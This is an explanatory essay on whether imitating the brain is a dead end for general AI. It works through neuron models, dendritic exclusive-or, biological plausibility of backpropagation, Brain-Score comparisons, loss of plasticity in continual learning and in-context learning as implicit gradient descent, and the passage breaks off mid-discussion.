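# Is imitating the brain a dead end for general AI? The argument from static models and brittleness

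## The argument and the systems it is about

Researchers have borrowed from the brain to build intelligent machines since the 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell mathematically. Most prominent AI systems today go back to that idea. They are deep networks, which are many-layered artificial neural networks whose connection strengths come from training on data. A smaller and largely separate line of work, brain simulation, uses computers to reproduce the activity of all or part of a real nervous system.

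Some critics hold that imitating the brain will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. They argue that deep networks copy only the brain's static structure, succeed only in closed settings with fixed rules, and fail when conditions change slightly. Their argument combines several kinds of claims, which do not all concern the same systems.

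### Artificial neurons, training and use

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the number that sets how strongly one artificial neuron affects another), adds up the results together with a constant, the bias, and passes the total through a function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the bias. A common choice for f returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −3, and a bias of −0.5. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.2 give 1.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.5, the total drops to −0.4 and the output is zero. Without the bend in f, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and the depth would add nothing.

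Engineers arrange these neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. At the start the weights are random and the network's answers are worthless. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error as a single number L, and works out for each weight how L would change if that weight changed a little. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

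new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The symbol η stands for the step size. Backpropagation is the usual way to compute these slopes, working from the last layer back to the first.

After training, when a network is put to use, its weights usually stay fixed. Its activations, meaning the neurons' outputs, still change with every input. *Abstract neural network*, a chapter of the online textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, describes the distinction between activations and weights as perhaps the most fundamental feature that all such models share. Calling a network in use "static" can therefore mislead, because its activations change constantly even though its weights are fixed.

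Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. Suppose a network learns to read digits from American envelopes and is then used on European ones, on which many people put a bar through the 7. The network is robust to that shift if it still reads the digits correctly, and brittle if its accuracy collapses. Deep Learning with Python's *Future of AI*, a textbook chapter, gives one reason to expect brittleness. It describes deep learning models as big parametric curves fitted to data and lists trouble with novelty among their limitations. A curve fitted to many points can be accurate between them but badly wrong in regions where there were none.

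An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the system gets it wrong. It is a more targeted test than a barred 7 that turns up in ordinary mail, because someone has searched for the change that would do the most damage. A system could handle one kind of input well and the other badly.

### Two ways of imitating a brain

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues spent three days training a deep network to read handwritten ZIP codes on mail. The network borrowed only a general scheme from biology, that of simple units passing signals along adjustable connections. It did not model any particular brain, and its builders wanted it to identify digits correctly, whether or not it did so the way a human brain does.

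The Blue Brain Project, which IBM and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne launched in 2005, aimed instead to simulate a column of mammalian cortex. By late 2007 its researchers had a first model of a rat's cortical column, with roughly 10,000 neurons and 100 million connections. They computed the cells' electrical behaviour from how the cells connect and how readily charged particles pass through their membranes. Many simulations of this kind use spiking neurons, which are model neurons that change over time and signal by brief pulses. Researchers judge such a model by whether its activity matches that of the tissue.

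These are different standards, and a system can meet one while failing the other. An excellent ZIP code reader is no evidence that anyone has understood cortex, and a faithful model of a cortical column might be unable to do any practical task. A weakness found in digit readers is therefore not automatically a weakness of simulated columns, and anyone who applies the finding to simulated columns has to give a reason.

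Brain-inspired systems fall in between, borrowing a feature of brains without modelling any particular brain. Deep networks borrow little, while neuromorphic chips borrow more, and some of these chips pass brief pulses between circuits much as nerve cells do. A neuromorphic chip is a brain simulation only if somebody has configured it to reproduce a real nervous system.

### Where the argument appears

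The compact form of the argument comes from a review article, *An overview of research on human-centered design* (Yue and Shyu, 2023), which divides work towards AGI into two schools. Yue and Shyu call the first "machine-centric" and identify it mainly with deep learning. They call the second "human-centered neuromorphic computing" and describe its aim as simulating the human brain as accurately as possible, in the belief that a precise enough description of its neural workings will yield a blueprint for AGI. In the terms used above, the second school is closer to brain simulation than to chip design.

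After setting out the hopes of this second school, they turn to doubts about it. They attribute the first to "some scholars", without naming or citing them. According to these scholars, deep structured learning (another name for deep learning) "only symbolically simulates the static structure of the human brain". These scholars also say that its achievements so far have come from closed systems with fixed and definite rules, that its robustness is poor, and that even the slightest unexpected change in its environment may make it fail.

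Yue and Shyu raise this objection against the school that wants to simulate the brain accurately, but all the evidence they give for it concerns deep learning, which they had assigned to the other school a few paragraphs earlier. In the same section, they report that neuroscientists regard deep learning's simulation of the brain as primitive and localized. If so, deep learning's failures are hardly evidence against simulating the brain accurately. Two later doubts in the section do apply to accurate simulation, namely that better scanning has not explained abstract thought and that money spent on neuroscience research might bring little return. But neither doubt concerns closed settings or brittleness.

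Yue and Shyu do not endorse the objection either. Elsewhere in the article, they write that mimicking the brain's principles could make general AI possible in the near future. They are more critical of deep learning, pointing out that a network built for face recognition cannot simply be switched to playing Go, or one built for Go to playing Chinese chess. They conclude that because AGI needs to switch between domains in this way, it will be difficult for deep learning systems to become AGI "no matter how they develop".

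Yue and Shyu were writing in March 2023, since they say that GPT-4, OpenAI's language and image model, had been released the day before. In the same article, they praise ChatGPT for handling varied language situations accurately. They do not comment on the tension between this praise and the report that deep learning has succeeded only under fixed and definite rules. Ordinary conversation has no complete set of rules and no final score.

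Four years earlier, three engineers had made a more careful version of the claim about closed settings in a Chinese science-policy journal. In *类脑智能与深度学习的几个问题与思考* (roughly, "Some problems and thoughts on brain-like intelligence and deep learning"), Jiao, Yang and Han (2019) argue that existing deep learning models do well in closed environments, where they find useful representations of the data for a specific task, because they depend on training examples that people have selected and prepared, and use many layers of nonlinear transformation to describe and memorize those data. They also find that the models don't adapt to new surroundings and are weak at learning independently or by gradual accumulation. The year before, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had listed ten hurdles for deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data and its poor generalization,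 as MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) reported.

Jiao and colleagues recommend more imitation of the brain. They call brain-like intelligence the future direction of AI, and they want it to copy the brain both in its models of neurons and synapses and in its overall structure. Part of their reasoning is that the brain adapts to change. Chemical signals called neuromodulators adjust the behaviour of its large networks to suit the present surroundings and goal, and Jiao and colleagues hope that borrowing this principle would help machines with unfamiliar tasks. So they treat a premise about change, which "some scholars" use to cast doubt on the brain-like route, as a reason to take it further.

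The wording of Yue and Shyu's passage also resembles the introduction to Wikipedia's *Deep learning* as it stood on 12 March 2022. According to that version, artificial neural networks "tend to be static and symbolic", while the brain of most living organisms is "dynamic (plastic) and analogue". It also gave "deep structured learning" as another name for the field and traced the networks' inspiration to "information processing and distributed communication nodes in biological systems", a phrase that appears word for word in Yue and Shyu's passage. The current introduction no longer contains the contrast between static networks and plastic brains.

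The two texts could share a source, and the unnamed scholars might have written before either, so none of this proves that anyone copied from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia sentence is also milder, since it describes a tendency and contains no conclusion about closed systems, brittleness or AGI.

### The premises

Put in order, with the conclusion that the context implies, the argument runs as follows:

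1. Deep networks imitate the brain only nominally.
2. What they imitate is static, whereas a living brain keeps changing.
3. Their successes come from closed environments, meaning settings in which the possible states, the rules and the measure of success are fixed in advance.
4. Small changes in conditions make them fail.
5. So this route will not reach AGI.

"Nominally" in the first premise is an interpretation of "symbolically", and probably the only one that makes the premise plausible. In AI, a "symbolic" system usually manipulates explicit symbols by hand-written rules, and deep networks became prominent as the alternative to such systems. If the premise means that deep networks resemble the brain only superficially, it has plenty of support. Shimon Ullman, writing in *Science*, described deep networks as the product of a "highly reductionist" approach to modelling cortical circuitry,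 and in the same sentence credited that approach with remarkable successes. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov calls artificial networks "huge simplifications", and the historian Matthew Cobb criticizes the McCulloch and Pitts scheme from which they grew more harshly. But being unlike the brain is not in itself a defect, a point also made in the article's title.

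The second premise needs to specify what is static. It could be the weights after training. *Connectionism, Complexity, and Living Systems* (2021) draws roughly this contrast. It describes static training versus biological plasticity (a network's capacity to change its connections through experience) as a critical difference, but adds that differences from biological networks do not make artificial ones inferior. The static part could also be the response to damage. A comparison table in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) contrasts the brain's dynamic rewiring with static redundancy in artificial networks. A network could be static in one of these respects but not the other, and quite possibly only one of them matters for general intelligence.

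Yue and Shyu's scholars speak of achievements "so far", a historical claim that later achievements can make out of date. They also write that the slightest change *may* cause failure, and one doctored image that fools one classifier is enough to establish that. To support a conclusion about AGI, the failures would have to be common under realistic changes, worse than those of people facing the same changes, and resistant to the fixes engineers can try. The passage also doesn't defend the further inference that because systems are brittle now, they will never have general intelligence.

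The argument also relies on an unstated premise, that closer likeness to the brain would help. Without it, the first two premises do not support the conclusion. Aeroplanes imitate birds only nominally, and their wings do not flap, but nobody infers that aviation is a dead end. A lack of likeness to the brain is a reason for pessimism only if intelligence needs the missing features.

Adding the premise repairs the case against deep networks but weakens the case against imitating the brain. If networks are brittle because they copy too little of the brain, or only its static features, the natural advice is to copy more of it, as Jiao and colleagues recommend. If copying more would not help, the objection to brain simulation may still hold, but it would need evidence from brain simulations, which "some scholars" do not offer.

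## How closely artificial neurons imitate real ones

In the first premise, "only symbolically" means that deep networks resemble the brain in name only. The phrase could also mean that the networks compute by manipulating discrete symbols, or that their signals are digital while the brain's are analog. The word seems to have been used in roughly the last sense in the old Wikipedia introduction.

Deep networks work by passing lists of numbers between layers, not by applying explicit rules to stored symbols such as "bird" or "x > 3". Nobody writes a rule for what the numbers mean. Language models take in and produce text as discrete units, usually words or pieces of words, but they start by replacing each unit with a list of numbers. A network can learn to do algebra, as a person can, without its own workings being algebra. Symbol manipulation much better describes the McCulloch and Pitts model,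 from which deep networks descend. According to Quanta Magazine, McCulloch and Pitts treated each nerve cell as a logic device, either on or off, and argued that networks of such cells could calculate with true and false statements.

The contrast between digital and analog signals is also weaker than it looks. A nerve impulse, or spike, is all-or-none, but the rate of spikes can carry a graded message. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron that fires more the further the maggot's body stretches. Modern artificial neurons have graded outputs too. The one in the previous section gave 0.5, and a slightly different input would have given 0.6. Only the computer running them is digital, because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Simulations of rat cortex also run on digital computers, so this objection would count equally against them.

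That leaves the nominal reading, which is true but vague until someone says what the networks leave out.

### One cell and one artificial neuron

The exclusive-or function is a standard test of what a single neuron can compute. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 when both are or neither is. Take a threshold neuron, which outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to meet four conditions:

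- neither input on: b ≤ 0
- only the first on: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second on: w₂ + b > 0
- both on: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights and bias satisfies all four conditions.

A second layer solves the problem. One hidden neuron fires when at least one input is on (weights of 1 and 1, bias −0.5), and another fires only when both are on (weights of 1 and 1, bias −1.5). An output neuron that gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, with a bias of −0.5, then computes exclusive-or. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* emphasized the limits of single-layer networks and dampened interest in neural networks for years.

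The proof covers any neuron whose response never falls as its total input grows. It does not cover a neuron that responds to a moderate total but not to a higher one. Parts of human neurons may behave this way. Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, in samples of human cortex. They found calcium spikes that were largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger. If two groups of synapses end on such a dendrite and each can bring it to threshold, either group alone sets off a large spike, but both together set off a smaller one. A single branch of one neuron could therefore compute something that textbooks assign to a two-layer network.

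Fişek and Häusser (2020) point out in *Are Human Dendrites Different?* that Gidon and colleagues' exclusive-or result came from a simplified model, which shows what such dendrites can do "in principle". The team did not observe a living cell computing exclusive-or on its natural inputs. Matthew Larkum, who took part in the experiments, said in remarks published by ECN Berlin that information was missing about how the dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

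A newer simulation shows that the timing of a neuron's inputs matters. In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Li, Sun and Zang (2026) used detailed models of three human neurons, each with two groups of synapses. When the inputs arrived at scattered times, either group alone made the cell fire, but both together held its voltage too high for it to produce spikes. This full pattern appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs with different random inputs, but failed completely when all the synapses were active at the same instant. Li and colleagues took their calcium mechanism from the Gidon team's model, so their work does not independently confirm it, and they say that direct tests in real neurons are still needed. They also warn against thinking of the cell as a digital logic gate, since its inputs and voltages remain graded.

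Exclusive-or is a single function of two inputs, whereas a cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested how large a deep network has to be to reproduce a neuron's full input-output behavior. They used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell (a common type of cortical neuron) from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed the simulation random patterns of synaptic input, recorded its voltage and spikes, and trained networks to predict both from the same input, one millisecond at a time.

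They began with a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit matched it. For the pyramidal cell, ordinary fully connected networks failed, and the team got a good fit only from a network with seven layers of 128 channels that processed a stretch of recent input. Given one moment when the cell fired and one when it did not, this network assigned the higher spike probability to the moment of firing about 99 per cent of the time. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the depth as five to eight layers.

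The NMDA receptor accounted for most of that depth. Its current depends on the local voltage, so the effect of a synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulated cell, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it.

Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure of five to eight layers an upper bound on the complexity of one biological neuron, because a smaller network that their training did not find might do as well. Quanta Magazine presents it as what a deep network needs. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with a set of internal memories that fade at different rates, as quantities inside a real cell do. It matched the spikes of the same simulated neuron with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, and a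 variant with a branching structure needed only about 8,000, compared with around 10 million in the earlier network. Much of the apparent complexity therefore came from using the wrong sort of network to describe the cell.

This problem affects comparisons between cells less when the same kind of network is fitted to each cell. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews one such comparison, in which networks of every depth tested matched a simulated human neuron less closely than a simulated rat neuron.

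These experiments establish that a standard artificial neuron is a poor model of a cortical cell. They also suggest that a modest network of artificial neurons can be a good model, at least of a simulated cell. If so, deep networks can capture the detail that a single artificial neuron lacks, and a critic who bases an argument about AGI on that missing detail has to explain why a larger number of simple units could not make up for it.

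### Backpropagation and the brain

Learning looks like a deeper difference. Shai and Larkum (2017), in *Branching into brains*, put backpropagation first among the features that people believe separate deep networks from brains. The reason is clear from what the algorithm needs to know. It gives every neuron an error signal δ, the slope of the network's error with respect to that neuron's total input. For a neuron j in a hidden layer,

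δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

Here zⱼ is neuron j's total input, and f′ is the slope of its output function. The sum runs over all the neurons k that j feeds, and wₖⱼ is the weight from j to k. The weight from an input i to neuron j then changes by −η × δⱼ × xᵢ.

A synapse between i and j could plausibly register xᵢ and something related to zⱼ, since both concern the two cells it joins. The sum is the problem, because it contains the errors of cells further along and the strengths of the synapses at the far end of neuron j's output fibre. Spikes normally travel away from the cell body along that fibre, and they do not carry back information about the strength of each distant synapse. Separate feedback fibres could carry the errors, but in exact backpropagation their strengths would have to equal those of the forward connections and stay equal as those changed. The cell would also have to distinguish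 error signals from ordinary input.

How the brain could implement backpropagation therefore remains an open question, according to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*. Several proposals relax backpropagation's requirements. Feedback alignment, for example, replaces the forward weights with fixed random weights in the backward pass. The network can often still learn, because its forward weights gradually adjust until the random feedback pushes them in a useful direction.

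Other proposals use dendrites. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, built a network whose neurons receive sensory input in one compartment and feedback from higher layers in another, much as pyramidal cells do. Because the compartments are electrically separate, the feedback can guide learning without mixing with the input, and neurons in different layers can coordinate their changes. The network learned to sort images better than one with a single layer, which shows that the extra layer was learning something useful. However, outperforming a single-layer network is a low bar in modern deep learning.

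The idea has since led to several related models. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) compares recent ones and argues that a cell with several compartments can let each synapse calculate an error signal locally. If this is right, the brain could follow roughly the same gradients as backpropagation without using the same procedure. The models show that this is possible, which weakens the claim that deep learning and the brain must learn in fundamentally different ways. To show that the cortex does this, researchers would need to measure error signals in living dendrites during learning.

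### Predicting the activity of real neurons

Networks built from unrealistic parts might still compute the same things as a brain. Neuroscientists test this by checking whether a network's activations can predict recordings from real neurons.

Brain-Score, an online benchmark for models of vision, includes recordings from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in recognizing objects. To score a network, researchers run it on the same images that the monkeys saw. They take the activations of one layer, compress them into a smaller set of numbers a₁, a₂, … and fit a weighted sum to each neuron's responses:

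predicted response = c + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …

The researchers choose the β's and the constant c using some of the images, then predict the neuron's responses to the rest. To calculate the share of variance explained, they divide the total squared error of these predictions by the total squared deviation of the neuron's responses from their average, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. They repeat this for every layer and keep the best score.

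According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), Yamins and colleagues found within a year or so of the 2012 deep learning breakthrough that networks trained to recognize objects had units that responded to images much as inferotemporal neurons do. For years afterwards, networks that recognized objects more accurately also predicted these neurons' responses better, and their mistakes came to resemble people's. Outside vision, networks trained on navigation have developed units like grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. Ev Fedorenko's team at MIT found that artificial networks and the human brain can process sentences in a similar way, according to Quanta Magazine.

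A network can score highly and still work very differently from the brain. Suppose a neuron responds to faces, and a network has separate units for eyes, round outlines and skin colour but none for faces. A weighted sum of those units could predict the neuron's response quite well. A high score therefore shows that a weighted sum of a layer's units can recover the information the neuron carries, but not that the brain arrives at that information by the same steps.

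*The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Čevora, 2019) argues that the likeness between the two comes from design decisions, not from similar underlying mechanisms. This argument has some support in vision, because convolutional networks took their basic plan from studies of the visual cortex in cats. But design does not explain all of the likeness. Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained only to classify objects matched visual neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. Nobody had designed the network to produce that result, which suggests that the task itself leads networks and brains to similar solutions.

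The more serious problem is that the trend has reversed. According to Linsley and colleagues, networks became better models of inferotemporal cortex until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The best networks at that level explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks have tended to predict those responses less well.

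Brain-Score's entries are varied and often of unknown origin, so Linsley and colleagues repeated the analysis on hundreds of publicly available networks, using different recordings made while monkeys looked at various parts of natural scenes. They found the same reversal. About 30 per cent of these networks recognized objects as accurately as people, and four did better. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small network designed in 2019. Among the more accurate networks, size, training data and architecture did not explain which ones were closer to the brain.

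The team's explanation is that the newer networks rely on different features of the image than people do. In an online game, people had marked the parts of pictures that helped to identify an object. The researchers worked out which pixels most affected each network's decision and compared them with the parts people had marked. Agreement was highest for a network of middling accuracy and dropped sharply for more accurate ones, which relied more on background textures and even on labels or watermarks.

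Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to use the features that people use. These networks predicted the inferotemporal neurons significantly better, although they still used ordinary artificial neurons trained in the ordinary way. So at least part of the divergence comes from what engineers train networks to do rather than from the crudeness of the units.

These findings support the first premise but weaken the argument as a whole. They confirm that today's vision networks resemble the brain only to a limited extent, and that progress in AI does not automatically increase the resemblance. But the networks that diverged from the brain were the ones that had become better at recognizing objects. If good performance on even this one task required resembling the brain, accuracy should not have kept rising while the resemblance decreased.

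### What a useful simplification may leave out

Many researchers accept that artificial neurons differ from real ones but deny that this matters. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that AI is "discovering new routes to intelligence", not re-creating human biology. Backpropagation, the method that made deep networks trainable, supports his view because it did not come directly from neuroscience.

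Aeroplanes fly without closely imitating birds, so the differences between artificial and real neurons do not by themselves show that artificial neurons are inadequate for AGI. But the comparison does not establish which features of the brain can safely be left out. Whether a simplified neuron is good enough depends on what people want the network to do. Sorting images into categories is a narrow test, so success at it does not show that simplified neurons are good enough for AGI.

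Some people who build neural networks think the usual simplification goes too far. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that biological detail could help networks to reason. In preliminary work from 2024, his team found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. But he says that too much detail takes a great deal of computing power and energy, and that researchers still need to find out how much is useful. The only way to find out is to add features one at a time and measure the effect of each. The scholars complain that deep learning copies a static structure, so their candidate for the missing feature is change.

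## Fixed weights and learning after training

The second premise contrasts something static in deep networks with a living brain that keeps changing. Critics still draw this contrast. *Brain Learning Principles Utilizing Non-Ideal Factors in Neural Circuits* (Feng and Du, 2026) describes AI systems as "solidifying into static systems once training completes", unable to keep learning when their surroundings change. This is partly right, but "static" could refer to several parts of a network, and a system with some fixed parts may still adapt.

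### What could be static

Most critics mean the weights, which stay fixed in use, whereas synapses in a brain strengthen and weaken with experience.

They could also mean the wiring, or which units connect to which. Engineers lay out the connections before training and rarely change the layout later. Training can in effect remove a connection by moving its weight to zero, but it cannot add one that the designers left out. A connectome, a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, is static in the same sense. Information can still take different routes through a fixed layout. Most language models are transformers, networks built around a component called attention, which calculates for each input how much every earlier word should influence the current one.

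"Static" could also describe how each unit responds over time. An artificial neuron always gives the same output for the same inputs, whereas a living neuron's response also depends on its recent past. But engineers can build networks whose output depends on earlier inputs. Recurrent networks feed activations from one moment into the next, and a language model uses the whole conversation so far each time it produces a word.

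To adapt, a system needs something that changes with experience and affects what it does next. That could be its weights, its activations or even a file of notes. A system with fixed weights may therefore still be able to adapt, although the fixed weights limit how it can do so and for how long.

François Chollet, the engineer who created the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, draws the stronger conclusion that a network with fixed weights can only retrieve what it stored during training. In Deep Learning with Python, he reasons that training stores information in the network's parameters (its weights and biases), making it a kind of database, which becomes static when the parameters are frozen. In his view, the network therefore copes with inputs much like its training data but breaks down on others. Chollet compares it to a thermostat because it cannot adapt while running to situations nobody prepared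 it for.

The weak step in this reasoning is the inference that a network with frozen parameters can only retrieve what it has stored. A spreadsheet program's code doesn't change while it runs, yet the program can fit a line to figures its programmers never saw. If a network's weights encode procedures as well as facts, the network might do something similar. Chollet partly agrees. He says that a language model has collected millions of small text-processing programs, but he thinks that it can only fetch and reapply them, and that it cannot solve problems that have no direct equivalent in its training data.

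### Why engineers freeze the weights

The training algorithm doesn't have to stop, so engineers could keep updating a network's weights while people use it. They rarely do, partly because new learning tends to damage old learning, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights and no bias is enough to show the problem:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A is to turn the input (1, 1) into 2, and task B is to turn (1, 0) into 0. Suppose that the network has learned A and has weights of (1, 1), which give 1 + 1 = 2. It now trains on B alone. Its output on (1, 0) is simply w₁, and the target is 0, so the error (half the squared difference) is

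L = ½w₁²

The slope of L is w₁ with respect to the first weight and zero with respect to the second. With a step size of 0.5, each step halves w₁, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on, and leaves w₂ at 1, so the weights approach (0, 1). The network has learned B, but on A it now gives 0 + 1 = 1, which is half the correct answer.

Yet weights of (0, 2) solve both tasks, giving 2 on A and 0 on B. Gradient descent missed this solution because B's error contains no information about A. If the network trains on both examples together, the combined error is zero only at (0, 2), and gradient descent with a small enough step reaches it. So the network had room for both tasks, and it forgot A because it trained on them one after the other.

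The same remedy is expensive in a large network. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that continuing to train on new data alone is usually ineffective, because the new data have either too much or too little influence compared with the old. The most common way to add a substantial amount of data is to discard the network and train another from scratch on everything, which may cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Developers therefore train a model, adjust it to meet their policy and safety goals, and freeze it before release. Freezing also means that people use the same model the developers tested.

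### Losing the ability to learn

Dohare and colleagues studied loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning new tasks. This is different from catastrophic forgetting, which affects tasks the network has already learned.

The main test used the labelled pictures in ImageNet. Pairing its 1,000 categories gives about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. A network trained on 1,200 images for one task, was tested on 200 others, and then moved on to the next pair. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy would mean that the network was learning less well. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they had lost much of their ability to learn at every step size shown. Some did worse than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and the rest did only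 slightly better than the linear network.

A second experiment removed forgetting as a factor by keeping all the earlier images available during training. The researchers taught a network five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, and at each stage compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same categories. Earlier learning helped at first but became a handicap after 40 categories. By the end, the network trained in stages was 5 per cent less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

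The worst failures came from a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million time steps. A standard learning algorithm did well until the first change, then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million the robot failed every time.

These results were a serious problem for anyone who hoped to make networks adaptable just by leaving the training switched on. But the same team also found remedies. During long training, many units had become dormant, and weights had tended to grow. Penalizing large weights helped in many cases. A method called continual backpropagation did best overall. It keeps a running score for each hidden unit, based on how active the unit is and how strong its outgoing connections are:

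score = average of |output| × Σ|outgoing weights|

Continual backpropagation occasionally replaces one of the lowest-scoring units. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not disturb what the network already does, and the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while so that it has time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 categories, replacing about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 eliminated the loss of plasticity. On the walking task, continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights together largely prevented it.

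Continual backpropagation, the remedy Dohare and colleagues propose for loss of plasticity, has something in common with Feng and Du's account of the brain, which treats noise as a resource for learning. Feng and Du conclude that AGI needs hardware that combines analog and digital signals, but continual backpropagation gets its randomness from an ordinary computer. Dohare and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity is not intrinsic to deep learning.

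Later work has found that how badly networks lose plasticity depends on how abruptly their tasks change. Most earlier tests switched tasks suddenly, for example by shuffling every pixel in a set of images. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, inserted intermediate stages between tasks, either by blending the old and new inputs or labels or by mixing examples from both. The networks then kept their plasticity for much longer. Liu and Mou argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only a little, so gradient descent can follow them, whereas a sudden change can leave the network stuck with a poor solution. Much real change is gradual, as when a word slowly acquires a new meaning, but a robot carried into an unfamiliar building faces an abrupt change.

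Abrupt changes in the training data cannot be the whole cause, though. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained small language models on eight languages in rotation, spending 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on each language before switching to the next. After each full round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. More training on the other languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but it eventually began to hinder all of them. The same thing happened in three of the smaller models when the team mixed all eight languages from the start, so that there were no abrupt changes.

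Larger models held out longer. The team fitted the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline, T, to the number of parameters in the model, P, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

By this formula, doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. A model with a billion parameters would start to decline after roughly 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in the study had 314 million parameters, and the team calls the measured effect relatively small. The finding suggests that size alone will not solve the problem, but it does not mean that large language models are about to stop learning.

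*AltNet* (2025) points out that researchers still don't know what causes the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured dormant units, growing weights and abnormal attention patterns, but none of these tracked the decline in every model. They also mention that other researchers tried a method for preserving plasticity on models with more than a billion parameters. That trial covered only eight tasks, perhaps too few for the problem to appear.

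### Learning from the input

The main reply to the criticism that trained networks are static is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples or instructions in its input without changing its weights. For instance, a language model given a few invented words and their meanings can often use them correctly in the next sentence.

A small case shows how fixed weights could do this. Suppose that the input contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, all following an unknown linear rule y = w·x, and then a new x whose y is missing. (The dot stands for multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding up the results.) An ordinary learning program would estimate w by reducing the total error

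L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The slope of this error with respect to w is

Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

If the program starts from w = 0, the slope is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the new x is

η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

An attention layer can calculate the same thing another way. It scores how well the current item matches each earlier item, then adds up information from the earlier items in proportion to their scores. In linear attention, a simplified version, the score is a plain dot product. If each example has the score xᵢ·x and passes on ηyᵢ, the sum equals the prediction above.

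Given the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a new input of 3, and η = 0.2, the layer computes 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is right for the rule "double it". If the examples were 1 → 5 and 2 → 10, the layer would give 15 with the same weights. The multiplier, 2 or 5, comes from the input and exists only in the activations, not in the weights.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out weights that make a linear attention layer do this. They then trained such layers on a stream of different regression problems, without telling them how to solve any, and found that training arrived at equivalent weights. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that this was no accident. For inputs drawn from a standard bell-shaped distribution,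 no other way of using a single layer of this kind gives a lower average error.

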